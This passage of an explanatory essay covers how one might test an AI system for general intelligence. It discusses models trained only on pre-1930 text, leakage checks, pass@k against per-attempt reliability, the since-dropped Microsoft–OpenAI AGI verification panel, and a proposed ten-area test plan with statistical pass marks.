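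The test is hard to run because telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on old text instead. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. Later knowledge can still get in through misdated books or modern introductions to old ones.

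Researchers look for such leaks by testing a model on events after its cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 historical events, measuring how unlikely the model rated a description of each one and testing whether the model could recall it. The model should rate descriptions of events after the cutoff as less likely, and if it correctly recalls one of those events, its training data probably included text from after that date.

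*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Nature*, describes two attempts. Michael Hla took a model trained on text from before 1900 and gave it some evidence that had puzzled physicists of the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. A second model, with a 1930 cutoff, could sometimes answer questions from the 1950s, a sign that later knowledge had leaked into its training.

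These results are weak evidence of what larger systems could do, because old text is scarce and a small model may have been trained on too little of it. The thought experiment was also a large hint. Even without a hint, the examiner tells the candidate which problem is worth solving, whereas Einstein had to decide that for himself. A clean pass would be very strong evidence of scientific ability, but one discovery in physics wouldn't show that the system could do anything else. A failure wouldn't show that it lacks general intelligence, because nearly all people would fail too.

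### What a pass licenses

A test is valid if its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. If the examiner picks tasks at random from a long list, success on the sample is good evidence about the rest of the list. However large the sample, it can't support a conclusion about kinds of task the list leaves out. To extend the conclusion to those, the examiner has to argue that success on so many different tasks, some of them new, would be very unlikely without general ability. If the system recognises the test and behaves differently afterwards, that would weaken even the conclusion about the list.

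The comparison with people needs as much care as the test. In the Turing test, GPT-4.5 fooled the interrogator in 69% of games with students and 76% of games with Prolific participants, so the result depended on which people took part. Tools and time also matter, because it is unfair to compare a system that can search the web with a person who can't. An examiner can also set a standard that most people would fail. If a typical skilled adult had an independent 90% chance of passing in each of ten areas, only about 35% of such adults would pass in all ten.

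A single score also doesn't show how reliable a system is. On the corrected physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91% at least once in four attempts, but averaged 79% per attempt. The 91% figure is relevant if someone can easily check each answer, but anyone who has to rely on the first answer needs the 79% figure.

AI systems sometimes fail at an easy step in a hard problem. In one physics problem, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out three difficult quantities, 48, 16 and 128. The correct answer was their sum, but in all four attempts the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. Ansari and colleagues found more than one case where the model got the physics right but lost track of what it had been asked to compute.

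AI systems' abilities can also vary between whole fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any, although similar agents had succeeded in mathematics. A month later OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof, so this gap may already have narrowed.

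One silly mistake is weak evidence against general intelligence, because clever people make silly mistakes too. It counts for more if the system repeats it on new versions of the task after someone has pointed it out. The strongest evidence against general intelligence would be a kind of task that most people can learn and the system can't. Success on harder tasks doesn't make up for that failure, because AI systems often have a hard skill without the easier one.

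### When a panel decides

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a claim or through 2030, whichever came first. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed the contract on his blog, quotes these terms. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged.

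The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies dropped the clause when they restructured their partnership in April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, whatever anyone concludes about AGI.

A panel would have faced every difficulty described here, with a great deal of money depending on its answer. It could have checked whether OpenAI's system met the contract's definition, but that wouldn't have settled whether the definition was the right one. Outsiders would have needed to see the tests to know how much to trust the verdict. A date is a much better trigger for a contract because both sides can easily verify it.

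### A test plan

Suppose the examiner defines general intelligence as doing at least roughly as well as skilled adults across ten areas of mental work, including learning new things. The developer hands over a fixed version of the system, with any notebook or tools it will normally have. After the handover, people outside the company write the tasks and make them look like ordinary work. Skilled adults do the same tasks with the same time and tools.

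| Part of the test | How the examiner marks it | Result that would count against general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 new tasks in each area | Two specialists work out each answer separately, without seeing the system's | 18 or fewer right in the same area twice, where skilled adults average 24 |
| Unfamiliar games and software | By the practice needed to reach a set level | Most people reach the level and the system doesn't, even with ten times the practice |
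| Contests in newly invented games | By the rules | The system loses nearly every game to people with the same practice |
| Open problems | With Lean or another reliable checker | None, because people fail at them too |

The second round in the first row guards against bad luck. A system as good as the adults, with an 80% chance of passing each independent task, would score 18 or less in a given area about 1% of the time. With ten areas, it would fail at least one in about 9% of tests. If the examiner then sets 30 fresh tasks in each failed area, the chance that such a system fails any area twice is less than one in a thousand.

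A system with a 40% chance of succeeding at each task in some area would fail both rounds about 98% of the time. A system with a 60% chance would avoid failing both rounds about two times in three, so an examiner who wants to detect smaller weaknesses needs more tasks.

The examiner should publish every attempt, including abandoned ones. The specialists should settle any disagreement over an answer without knowing whether it came from a person or the system. Solving open problems can show that the system exceeds people in one area, but it shouldn't make up for a failure in another. Anyone who thinks the ten areas leave out something essential can propose an eleventh, with a pass mark, before the test begins.
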